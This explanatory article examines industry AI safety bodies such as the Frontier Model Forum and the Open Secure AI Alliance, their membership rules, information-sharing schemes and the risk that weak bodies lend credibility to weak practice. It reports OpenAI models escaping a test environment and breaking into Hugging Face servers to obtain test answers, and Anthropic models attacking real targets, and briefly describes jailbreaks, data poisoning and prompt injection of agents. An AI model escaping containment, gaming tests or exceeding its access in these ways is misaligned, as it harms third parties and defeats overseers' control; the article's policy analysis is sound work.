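# Industry bodies for AI safety and the risk that they legitimise weak practice

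## What an industry body for AI safety is

An industry body for AI safety is an organisation that AI companies found, pay for or run, and through which they share safety information and try to agree on good practice. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a US non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. It focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models whose capabilities are at or near the best available. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch their own safety standards body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would operate without government oversight.

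People who worry about the risks of AI disagree about whether industry bodies help. Some want more of them, or broader ones, so that more labs can coordinate on safety and learn from each other's mistakes. Critics reply that a body without firm safety requirements gives its members a reputation for care that their practices don't justify. Others think companies can write and police their own rules, but only if a public agency can reject the rules and punish the body itself. Whether a body helps depends largely on what it demands of its members and what it can do to one that falls short, neither of which is easy to tell from its name.

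### Pledges, associations, standards bodies, self-regulators and regulators

People apply the term "self-regulation" to arrangements with very different powers. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and what happens to a company that doesn't.

A public pledge is the lightest arrangement. Companies sign a text, sometimes one they have negotiated with a government, and each decides how to carry it out. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it usually identifies key risks, sets capability thresholds, provides for tests of whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards when it has. Each company writes its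 own framework, and the pledge did not appoint an inspector to check compliance. A company that breaks its pledge can expect bad press and perhaps, in some countries, a legal claim that it misled its customers.

A trade association is a standing organisation with staff, dues and a board that the members choose. The members decide what it publishes, which is mostly advice. Few associations have inspectors. An association can usually expel a member, but the company then carries on in business as before.

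In a technical standards body, committees of specialists write detailed specifications, usually by consensus. The specialists may come from companies, universities and governments. An independent certifier, or a customer who wants proof before signing a contract, normally checks whether a company meets the standard, and a company that fails loses the certificate or the sale. Standards for how software connects are partly self-enforcing. For example, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), an industry group with 305 member organisations, promotes open standards that let AI agents work together. An agent that departs from a shared protocol fails to connect, and its maker finds out the same day. Safety standards need outside checks far more, because a developer that doesn't properly test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen may not notice any problem.

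A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is also a private body, but it writes binding rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel them, usually under a government agency's supervision. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that FINRA is the model for SAFA, though the plan so far doesn't include supervision by a public agency.

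A regulator is a public agency that draws its powers from a statute. Its rules bind companies that never agreed to them, its staff can investigate, and a breach can lead to fines or a court order. Government involvement alone does not make an arrangement regulation. The White House finalised a framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, but the tests are voluntary, so a developer can decline them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

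### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The FMF is legally a trade association, a Delaware corporation with 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. A charity would normally have 501(c)(3) status. The FMF's three core mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help share information between industry, government, academia and civil society. It concentrates on severe risks to the public, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders originally also promised to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, but this goal is no longer among the mandates.

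In keeping with the word "support" in the first mandate, the FMF publishes guidance rather than standards that a certifier could test a company against. It has published a fair amount for a small organisation. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports by September 2026, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to the security of AI agents. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pot from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, pays for research. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the fund awarded $4 million to twelve recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to eleven in its second. Under the last mandate, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

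Member fees fund the FMF. Its first tax return, available on the website Siviq, covers July 2023 to June 2024 and records $2,000,000 in membership dues and almost no other income. The FMF had four members for nearly all of that year. Revenue for fiscal 2025, with six members, was $3 million. Both figures work out to $500,000 a member, which suggests a flat fee, although the FMF does not state one in either document. That sum is trivial for any of these companies, so it is unlikely to keep a frontier developer out, and a developer threatened with losing it would learn little about how seriously its peers took a breach.

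The same companies control the FMF. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the FMF's tax return, and an executive director, Chris Meserole, runs the organisation day to day. The return also counts four of the five voting board members as independent. This could mislead a casual reader, because for US tax purposes independence mostly means that a director takes no pay from the organisation and has no reportable dealings with it, so a Microsoft executive appointed by Microsoft can qualify. The December 2025 annual report lists six board members, one from each company, and four of them have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. In 2023 the founders announced that, within months, an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" would help guide strategy, but the annual report lists no such board.

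Unusually for a business league, the FMF states that it does not lobby. Its first tax return is consistent with this, reporting no more than $2,000 of lobbying spending, all of it in-house. It does communicate with the government. By September 2026 it had filed five responses to US government consultations and drafts, and in June of that year Meserole testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he said he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels", and to give companies clearer guidance on what competition and export-control law allows them to share. US lobbying law exempts testimony to Congress, so this did not legally count as lobbying. Still, the FMF's members would welcome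 this advice, and its no-lobbying policy does not stop any of them from lobbying individually.

Amazon and Meta joined the FMF's four founders in May 2024. Meserole named the same six companies in his testimony of 4 June 2026, and the FMF's list of announcements showed no new members after Amazon and Meta as of that September. When the FMF later released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, it quoted officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody from Meta. The missing quotation is weak evidence that Meta has left, and the FMF has announced no departure. It probably still has six members in December 2026.

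### Which models count as frontier models

Before a company can apply to the FMF, it needs to know whether it is eligible. The 2023 definition was awkward because the founders described frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. No existing model can meet that definition for long if it is read literally.

The present definition solves this with a time lag. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose the best model that has been widely deployed for a year scores 60 on some test, and the newest leader scores 90. A model that scores 65 counts as a frontier model, although it is far behind the leader, until the leader has also been widely deployed for a year. The threshold therefore rises about a year behind the field,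 and a developer six or nine months behind the leaders can still qualify. The FMF deliberately made the definition broad to bring in more companies that could contribute.

Lawmakers have mostly used a different measure, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used to train a model. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), EU law sets the threshold at 10^25, while California and New York set it at 10^26. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, and an official can check it. Whether a model meets the FMF's definition depends on what rivals released a year ago and on which tests are considered. The FMF allows for "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments" and does not fix a list. That is reasonable because benchmarks go out of date so quickly, but it leaves borderline cases to the judgement of whoever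 handles the application.

### What a company must show to join

The FMF groups its entry requirements under three headings: capability, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. In Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* these break down into six demands on an applicant:

1. It must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
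2. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society.
3. It must publicly disclose its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks.
4. It must provide evidence of processes for assessing the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and those processes must be ones that may lead it to delay or suspend deployment.
5. It must provide evidence that it supports AI safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of the effects of frontier AI on society.
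6. It must commit to taking part in the FMF's workshops and activities, and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

This is stricter than the founders' 2023 requirement, which asked applicants only to demonstrate a "strong commitment" to safety through technical and institutional approaches. A developer cannot join if its managers deny that their models could endanger the public, or if it keeps its safety guidelines secret.

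The fourth demand is the toughest, since it applies when safety costs money, but it is weaker than it looks. A company needs a process that *may* stop a release. The process need not have stopped one, and the requirement sets no level of danger at which it would have to. A developer that halts a launch on slight evidence of risk and one that has never halted anything could both qualify.

Outsiders can verify only some of this. The acknowledgement of risk and the guidelines are public, and by February 2026 each member had published a frontier AI framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Companies submit the evidence about their review processes and research to the FMF. When Amazon and Meta joined, the FMF said that they, like all its members, had had to show "a demonstrated track record" of building safety measures into development, but its announcement did not include the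 evidence. The phrase "track record" also overstates the requirements, which cover documents, procedures and support for research. None of the six concerns how a company's released models have behaved, or whether it followed its own guidelines when under time pressure.

The larger gap is what happens after admission. The FMF's published membership rules do not name who judges an application, set a minimum standard for the guidelines, or provide for periodic review of whether a member still qualifies. They also include no process for complaints from employees or the public, and no procedure for suspending, fining or expelling a member. The FMF's bylaws may well contain an expulsion clause, as most associations' bylaws do, but the membership rules do not state what a company would have to do to lose its place. If a member quietly weakened its framework a week before a major launch, the published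 rules would make nobody responsible for detecting it. If somebody did notice, the decision would presumably fall to the board, where the other seats belong to the company's direct competitors, each of which may someday want to change its own framework.

One defence of the omission is that an organisation that exists partly to pass on warnings has a reason to keep careless companies as members, so that the warnings reach them. On this view, membership is a way to receive warnings, but a reader who sees a company's name on the FMF's website may take it for a mark of quality.

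### Other bodies

Several other organisations bring AI companies together on safety, security or standards. The ones below differ from the FMF mainly in breadth.

| Body | Founders | Purpose | Entry requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 2016 | Recommendations on responsible AI from companies, academics, charities and media organisations | Support for its mission and principles; open to non-profits as well as companies |
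| MLCommons | Technology companies and academics behind the MLPerf speed tests, 2020 | Shared benchmarks for the speed and safety of AI systems | A membership agreement and, for companies, dues |
| AI Alliance | IBM and Meta, with some fifty other organisations, 2023 | Open-source AI research, tools and advocacy | Commitment to open AI and to joint projects |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Google and other companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, 2024 | Guidance and open-source tools for securing AI systems | Fees for sponsors; a contributor agreement with its host, the standards organisation OASIS Open |
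| AI Industry Alliance (China) | Chinese research institutes and companies, with the backing of government ministries, 2017 | Industry standards, testing and, since 2024, voluntary safety commitments | An application to the alliance |

On paper, the FMF has stricter entry requirements for AI developers than any other body in the table. It also has the narrowest focus, and in 2024 it described itself as the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. The broader organisations can admit a university or a bank because membership implies little about how anyone trains or releases a powerful model. Some of their work could still be relevant to how developers do this. MLCommons, for instance, has a test that compares how safely a model responds in normal use with how safely it responds when someone is trying to get round its safeguards, and it calls the difference the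 "resilience gap". Buyers and regulators can compare this number across companies, and a framework in each company's own words provides no such measure, but someone else has to decide how large a gap is too large.

Most big developers belong to several of these bodies at once, but several were absent from the AI Alliance when it began. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* pointed out that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were not members, and suggested that some might have stayed out because of the FMF. Meta, which had co-founded the alliance to promote open models, joined the FMF about five months later.

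## The case for more and broader bodies

People who want more industry bodies usually start from competition. A lab that slows down alone to work on safety may lose its place to a rival. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement Pacing the Frontier (2026), which warns that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had similarly argued in June that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field and achieve little else, as Quartz (2026) reported. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs,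 in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped too.

### The two-lab problem

An example shows why labs might want a common rule. Suppose two labs are about to release competing models. Each can spend three more months testing its model and fixing the problems it finds, or it can rush. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| | Lab B takes time | Lab B rushes |
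|---|---|---|
| **Lab A takes time** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both labs take time to test their models, both models are safer and neither lab falls behind. If one lab rushes while the other is still testing, it wins customers and investors. If both rush, neither gains a lead and both run a higher risk of a serious accident.

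Lab A scores one point more by rushing, whatever Lab B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B takes its time, and 2 rather than 1 if B rushes. Lab B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if neither rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that holds both labs to the three months removes the fear of falling behind, provided that a lab loses more by breaking the rule than the one point it gains by rushing.

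That proviso matters a lot. If the penalty is F and the chance of detecting a breach is p, the expected penalty for rushing is pF, so the rule works only if pF is greater than 1. If half of all breaches are detected, a penalty slightly above 2 is enough. If one in ten is detected, the penalty must exceed 10, and if none is, no penalty is large enough.

Some breaches are easy to see, because anyone can check when a lab released a model and whether it has published a safety framework. Outsiders can't easily check whether the testers had three months or three weeks, or how a lab uses a model that it keeps for its own staff. This is a problem for the signatories of Pacing the Frontier, because their main worry is automated AI research, which labs do in private.

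Labs that face each other repeatedly can also keep to a rule without a formal penalty. A lab that breaks the rule gets 4 instead of 3 once. If its rival then stops cooperating, the lab that broke the rule gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round, and after two such rounds it has lost more than it gained. But this works only if the rival notices the breach and the later rounds matter. If automated research gave one lab a lead that nobody could close, the threat of retaliation would not deter that lab.

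The table may be too gloomy, though. Lab leaders who really believed that a race could end in catastrophe would value rushing alone at less than 4. If they put it at 2.5, they would do better to take their time as long as the other lab did the same. Both labs could still rush out of mutual suspicion, so each would need confidence in the other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed Pacing the Frontier because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. On this version of the argument, even a body without sanctions could do some good by letting lab leaders show each other what they are doing.

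The leaders' public views moved in this direction during 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September. These are only statements, and a lab's commitment to them will be tested when a rival is about to release a better model.

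The argument also assumes that the rule covers everyone who matters. If a third lab stays outside and rushes, the two careful ones are back in the weak position in the table. This is one reason many people who accept the argument want governments involved. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort. By December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for state and federal measures to act as speed limits on frontier models, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*. So the collective-action argument supports a body with verification, broad coverage and a real penalty, which no existing industry body for AI safety has. The more modest case for existing bodies is that they can start at once on matters where labs have less reason to cheat.

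### Passing on warnings

Labs can agree to share warnings more easily than they can agree to slow down. A lab that tells its rivals about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) gives away little that would help them win customers, and it may spare the whole industry a scandal. Each lab is tempted to receive warnings without writing up its own, but much less than it is tempted to release a model first.

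Warnings about flaws in AI systems often don't reach everyone who needs them when there is no shared channel for reporting. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, from the research group MIT AI Risk Initiative, finds that even experienced testers often don't know where to send a report, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media. A report to one developer also does nothing to speed a report to another. This matters because developers train their models in similar ways, so a trick that works on one model may well work on a competitor's.

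The FMF's main answer is its information-sharing agreement of March 2025. The FMF had tried the idea on a small scale first. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, it helped to notify the researchers doing the equivalent work at other member companies. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement itself covers three categories of information:

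- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data used to train a model.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share the identity of a suspected attacker or the signs of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

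Suppose a tester at one company finds a prompt that gets its model to explain a dangerous step in growing a virus. The agreement is voluntary, so the company decides whether to share the finding. If it does, the finding goes through a confidential channel to the other members, ideally to the people who build the relevant safeguards. They can then try the same prompt on their own models.

The agreement limits what recipients may do with a finding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A recipient could add the attack to its tests, for example, or generate training examples that teach its model to refuse. It could not use the finding for unrelated product improvements. This gives the sender some protection, though companies would have trouble detecting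 a breach inside a rival. The paper does not mention any duty to fix a flaw or to tell the sender what happened.

The FMF's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that in the first year members had "successfully shared the covered information", including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported that the FMF had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that a legitimate scientist and a would-be attacker might both ask. In May the FMF added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

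The FMF did not describe any of these improvements. It also did not publish the number of reports, how many of the six companies had sent one, or how quickly anyone acted on them. Some secrecy is sensible, because a working jailbreak for a bioweapons safeguard is dangerous to publish, but the FMF could safely state how many warnings led to a fix without describing any attack. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the channel is busy or carries only a few emails a month, and the only organisation vouching for it depends on its members' fees.

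The Frontier Model Forum has a serious argument for keeping the channel separate from regulators. Its May brief distinguished information sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a public authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. If sharing a worry with other labs could trigger a legal duty to report it, the Forum argued, companies would "rationally limit what they share". This is probably right, because a tester with a half-understood result will be more candid with a peer than with an agency that can fine the company. But the argument also suits the members, and it would be more persuasive if they published some evidence of what their candour has achieved.

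### Shared tests and guidance

Labs also gain from agreeing on how to test. If two developers report that their models can't help a novice make a weapon, readers will want to know whether they asked similar questions and tried equally hard to get answers. A common method makes the results comparable. It also saves money, since a hard new test is expensive to build and every lab can use it once it exists.

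Good tests now become obsolete quickly. In his testimony to Congress, Meserole cited CyBench, which measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in it. Once several models can do that, evaluators can no longer use the test to tell which is more dangerous. Meserole called for harder benchmarks based on realistic attacks, and for uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. One lab could pay for this work alone, but its rivals would share the benefit, so a joint effort is likely to produce more of it.

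The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports on most parts of a safety framework, including capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments. Its guidance on AI agents, which Meserole summarised for Congress, shows how specific its advice can be. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or sending emails. The guidance divides an agent's security into four layers: the model, the software harness around it, the environment it runs in and the outside tools it can use. The model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, but the environment and the tools allow firmer controls, which can limit the damage when the model does something unexpected.

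Meserole then described the "lethal trifecta" of agent security. An agent becomes much riskier when it can read private data, encounters material from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. For instance, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and the agent may follow them and send the private data away. One remedy for riskier uses is to ensure that no single agent has all three abilities at once.

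This advice is useful because an engineer could check an agent against that rule in an afternoon. But Meserole let the companies that deploy agents decide how to balance security against usability, and so which uses are risky enough to need the rule. The guidance gives them a method but no threshold for unacceptable risk. A standards committee could make this kind of guidance firmer. INCITS, an American information technology standards body, already has a project on a framework for managing frontier AI risks, and the FMF contributes to standards efforts.

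### Why one body may not be enough

All of this helps the six members most. Anyone can read the guidance that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) publishes, but companies outside it have no right to its private warnings. In February 2026 the FMF planned a pilot to share information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it was still working to expand. If a jailbreak works on most models, an attacker blocked by the six members can try it on models from Mistral, Cohere or SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok.

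Some developers may not be able to join the FMF. A small research group that adapts other people's models might not meet its requirements on capability and funding but could still release something dangerous. A body could admit such groups on easier terms, or let them receive warnings without becoming full members.

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also have different problems. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a jailbreak the same day, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of these things, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so most of the protection has to come before release. A warning that would be very useful to a closed developer a week after release may therefore be nearly useless to an open one. A body for open developers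 might do better to concentrate on shared pre-release tests.

The FMF also leaves a gap in the kinds of event it covers. On 31 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Such a mistake by a developer's staff fits poorly into the FMF's categories of flaws in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, but labs would presumably still want to know how it happened. By September the FMF's list of publications had nothing on whether either company had warned other members.

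Chinese labs are the hardest to recruit. All six FMF members are American, and three of them announced in April 2026 that they would use the FMF to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. A Chinese lab would probably not report its own vulnerabilities to an organisation that treats companies like it as a threat. Yet Anthropic's conditions for a credible slowdown require labs in several countries. Broader bodies can sometimes recruit Chinese companies, as the Agentic AI Foundation did when it admitted Ant Group to its work on agent standards in October 2026. This is modest evidence, because companies have a commercial reason to make their products work together and can do so without revealing many secrets. A new body would probably have to choose a similarly narrow subject, and one where no country gains from another's failure, such as keeping models from helping with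 pathogens.

Adding more bodies also has a drawback. The MIT researchers complained that existing reporting channels "don't talk to each other" and use incompatible categories of harm, and every new channel could make this worse. The FMF has promised to make its practices compatible with other channels where appropriate. AI security was already a crowded field. The Coalition for Secure AI works on model theft, data poisoning and other attacks, according to Neowin's *Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and others form Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*. A new organisation is easiest to justify when it brings in developers that existing ones can't reach, or handles events that they ignore.

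### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance can claim to do both. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen founding members. A week later it had more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists two FMF members, Amazon and Microsoft, alongside developers outside the FMF, including SpaceXAI, Mistral, Cohere and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. In September Nvidia handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects.

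The Alliance's central claim is that open tools make AI safer because defenders can protect themselves better when they can inspect a system, change it and run it on their own computers. The founding statement's best evidence comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. When the company tried to analyse the attack, closed AI tools blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and used it to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. GLM is a Chinese model, but the list of partners does not include its developer or other leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek.

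This is a good argument about cybersecurity. A defender who finds a bug can fix it, sometimes within hours, so wide access to capable tools can leave everyone better protected. The argument is less convincing for other dangers. If an open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen, doctors with the same model still could not produce a vaccine within hours. The comparison with open-source software also has limits, because a programmer can read source code and see what it does but can learn very little from reading a model's billions of parameters. Open weights have the real advantage of letting independent researchers run their own tests, but nobody can recall a model that fails them.

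NVIDIA conceded that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but said these risks "are not unique to open systems". This is true, since people jailbreak closed models too, but the disagreement is about how much easier openness makes misuse, and for which kinds of harm. The founding statement contains no estimate of either.

Joining the Open Secure AI Alliance commits a company to very little. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites industry, researchers and governments to contribute open tools or research, work on shared standards and "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators". It does not ask members to publish a safety framework or to test a model before releasing it. Members have contributed useful tools, such as Microsoft's toolkit for finding risks in AI systems and Okta's software for giving agents verifiable identities, but a company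 can do this and still release its models carelessly.

Members would do more under the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft scheme for learning from incidents involving AI agents. The Alliance opened it for public comment in August, and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) set out the main terms. Members would report certain near misses and any incident in which an AI system entered someone else's system without permission or breached confidential information. They would keep evidence such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, notify the affected organisations as soon as possible, and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, a preliminary public account would follow within 30 days, and an update on repairs within 90.

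The draft has no exception for honest mistakes: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A developer that believed its agent was attacking a simulation would still have to report the attack if the target turned out to be real. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents closely match this scenario, but neither company has joined the Alliance.

SAFE would have stricter reporting rules than the FMF's agreement, although the Alliance has much looser conditions for membership. SAFE defines events that members must report and sets deadlines, whereas FMF members decide each time whether to share. The FMF would leave most near misses to voluntary channels and warns that hurried reports may be unreliable. SAFE's staged deadlines partly address this concern because the first report need not contain a full explanation.

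Compliance would still depend on goodwill. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the scheme as a way to learn, without "focusing on blame or enforcement", and compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Members would have no formal legal protection for what they disclose, so a company's lawyers might advise it to call an incident something else. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but agreeing with a draft doesn't oblige them to do anything. If members report embarrassing incidents on time, SAFE will have achieved something the FMF has not yet publicly demonstrated.

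The Alliance works mainly on cybersecurity. It complains on its website that much of the discussion of AI safety "has focused on the model alone", and draws attention to identity checks, permissions, containment and recovery. These measures matter for model safety too, because good containment limits what a misbehaving agent can do. But the Alliance has no programme on biological weapons and sets no limit on the capabilities of models whose weights members release. Open-weight developers therefore still lack a body for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish.

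### Safety work that suits the members

One objection to all these bodies is that their work may drift towards what is good for business. The Alliance does little to hide its link to business interests. It began as part of a wider campaign for open-weight AI, for which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies had signed a public letter three days earlier, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. In its founding statement, the Alliance asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and Nvidia sells chips to the many companies that run such models. The move to the Linux Foundation gives the Alliance a host that doesn't sell chips, but the Linux Foundation had also signed the letter, according to its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*.

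The FMF's work on adversarial distillation is a better test of the objection, because the FMF has a narrower mandate and a policy against lobbying. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can also do it without permission, by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, and so gain some of that model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

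The safety argument is that distillation transfers abilities more readily than safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) warns that a student model can become good at coding while learning little of its teacher's safety training. Meserole testified that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI programmes, and that state-backed hackers could then use the results against the United States. If developers release distilled models openly, criminals can also use them without any safeguards.

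People outside the industry share at least part of this concern. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued that Chinese companies are trying to distil leading models into competing ones, some with possible military uses, and that the industry's own defences are necessary but insufficient. Distillation also weakens the case for taking time over safety, because it shortens the lead that would let a lab pause without being overtaken. The subject fits the FMF's existing categories, too, since a company that opens false accounts to extract a model's answers is plausibly a threat seeking unauthorised access.

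The commercial interest is just as plain, since members spend enormous sums on training models and distillation lets competitors undercut them. The FMF's definition closely matches that interest. Distillation counts as authorised if it happens within a company or under a permissive licence, while adversarial distillation often involves breaking the developer's terms of use. The distinction therefore depends largely on permission, although the stated danger is missing safeguards. A company could distil its own model into a small one with weak safeguards, and the distillation would be authorised. A rival that copied the model without permission and then added excellent safeguards would probably still count as adversarial.

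The brief lists the commercial advantages of authorised distillation and then describes how outsiders extract a model's reasoning. It gives no advice on preserving safeguards in authorised student models, though one would expect some if missing safeguards were the main concern.

The timing adds to the suspicion. OpenAI and Google both raised distillation publicly on 12 February 2026, OpenAI in a letter to a congressional committee. The FMF published its brief on 23 February, the same day Anthropic posted its own account of distillation attacks. On 6 April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said they would work through the FMF to detect Chinese copying and report on it publicly, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The companies had now promised to report publicly on their competitors, but the FMF had published no example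 of a safety flaw that its members had fixed after a shared warning.

In June Meserole told Congress that any effort to secure critical infrastructure "will be ineffective without a parallel effort to address adversarial distillation". This is an overstatement, because a water company that repairs its outdated software is safer whether or not anyone copies Claude. In a footnote to his request for clearer legal guidance on sharing, he added that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

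The risk the FMF chose is still real, though reducing it also happened to serve its members' profits. Industry bodies will usually find it easiest to act on such risks, and the public can benefit when they do. It is less clear whether the FMF would put as much effort into a risk whose remedy costs its members money, such as a minimum testing period before each release. Its published work so far contains no such requirement.

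## The worry that a weak body makes weak practice look acceptable

An AI company that joins a safety body can mention its membership to customers, journalists and legislators. This is harmless if the company had to do something difficult to get in. But if the body asks for little, or never checks whether members do what it asks, a company with poor safety practices can also join and gain reputational or political credit that its practices don't warrant.

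The objection applies to bodies whose requirements are too low or go unchecked, not to coordination itself, and someone who holds it can also want a strict body to exist. The problem is that people outside the industry may take a body's reassuring name as evidence that its members train and release their models carefully. If labs warned each other about jailbreaks through a private, unnamed mailing list, it would not give outsiders that impression.

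### Who objects, and to what

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission who writes for the Brookings Institution, has made this case repeatedly during 2026. But when the heads of several AI companies proposed a standards body at the G7 summit in June, he recommended that governments accept the offer with two changes. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he wanted government and civil society to help write the standards and someone to enforce them, since "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He took his models from finance, where a country that ignores the Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering risks being blacklisted, and national regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.

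Wheeler feared that companies would prefer to keep the standards purely technical, which would offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance". Much of his July article is about competition rather than dangerous models, including whether application developers can get fair access to computing power. His reasoning also applies to safety, because a body could standardise the format of a test report without requiring anyone to delay a release over its contents.

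In September, Wheeler (2026) turned to safety directly in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stressing that labs must be made to take decisions in the public interest. In October, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) complained that President Trump's new accord with AI companies left them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council (2026), in *What could make AI self-regulation work?*, similarly thought the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

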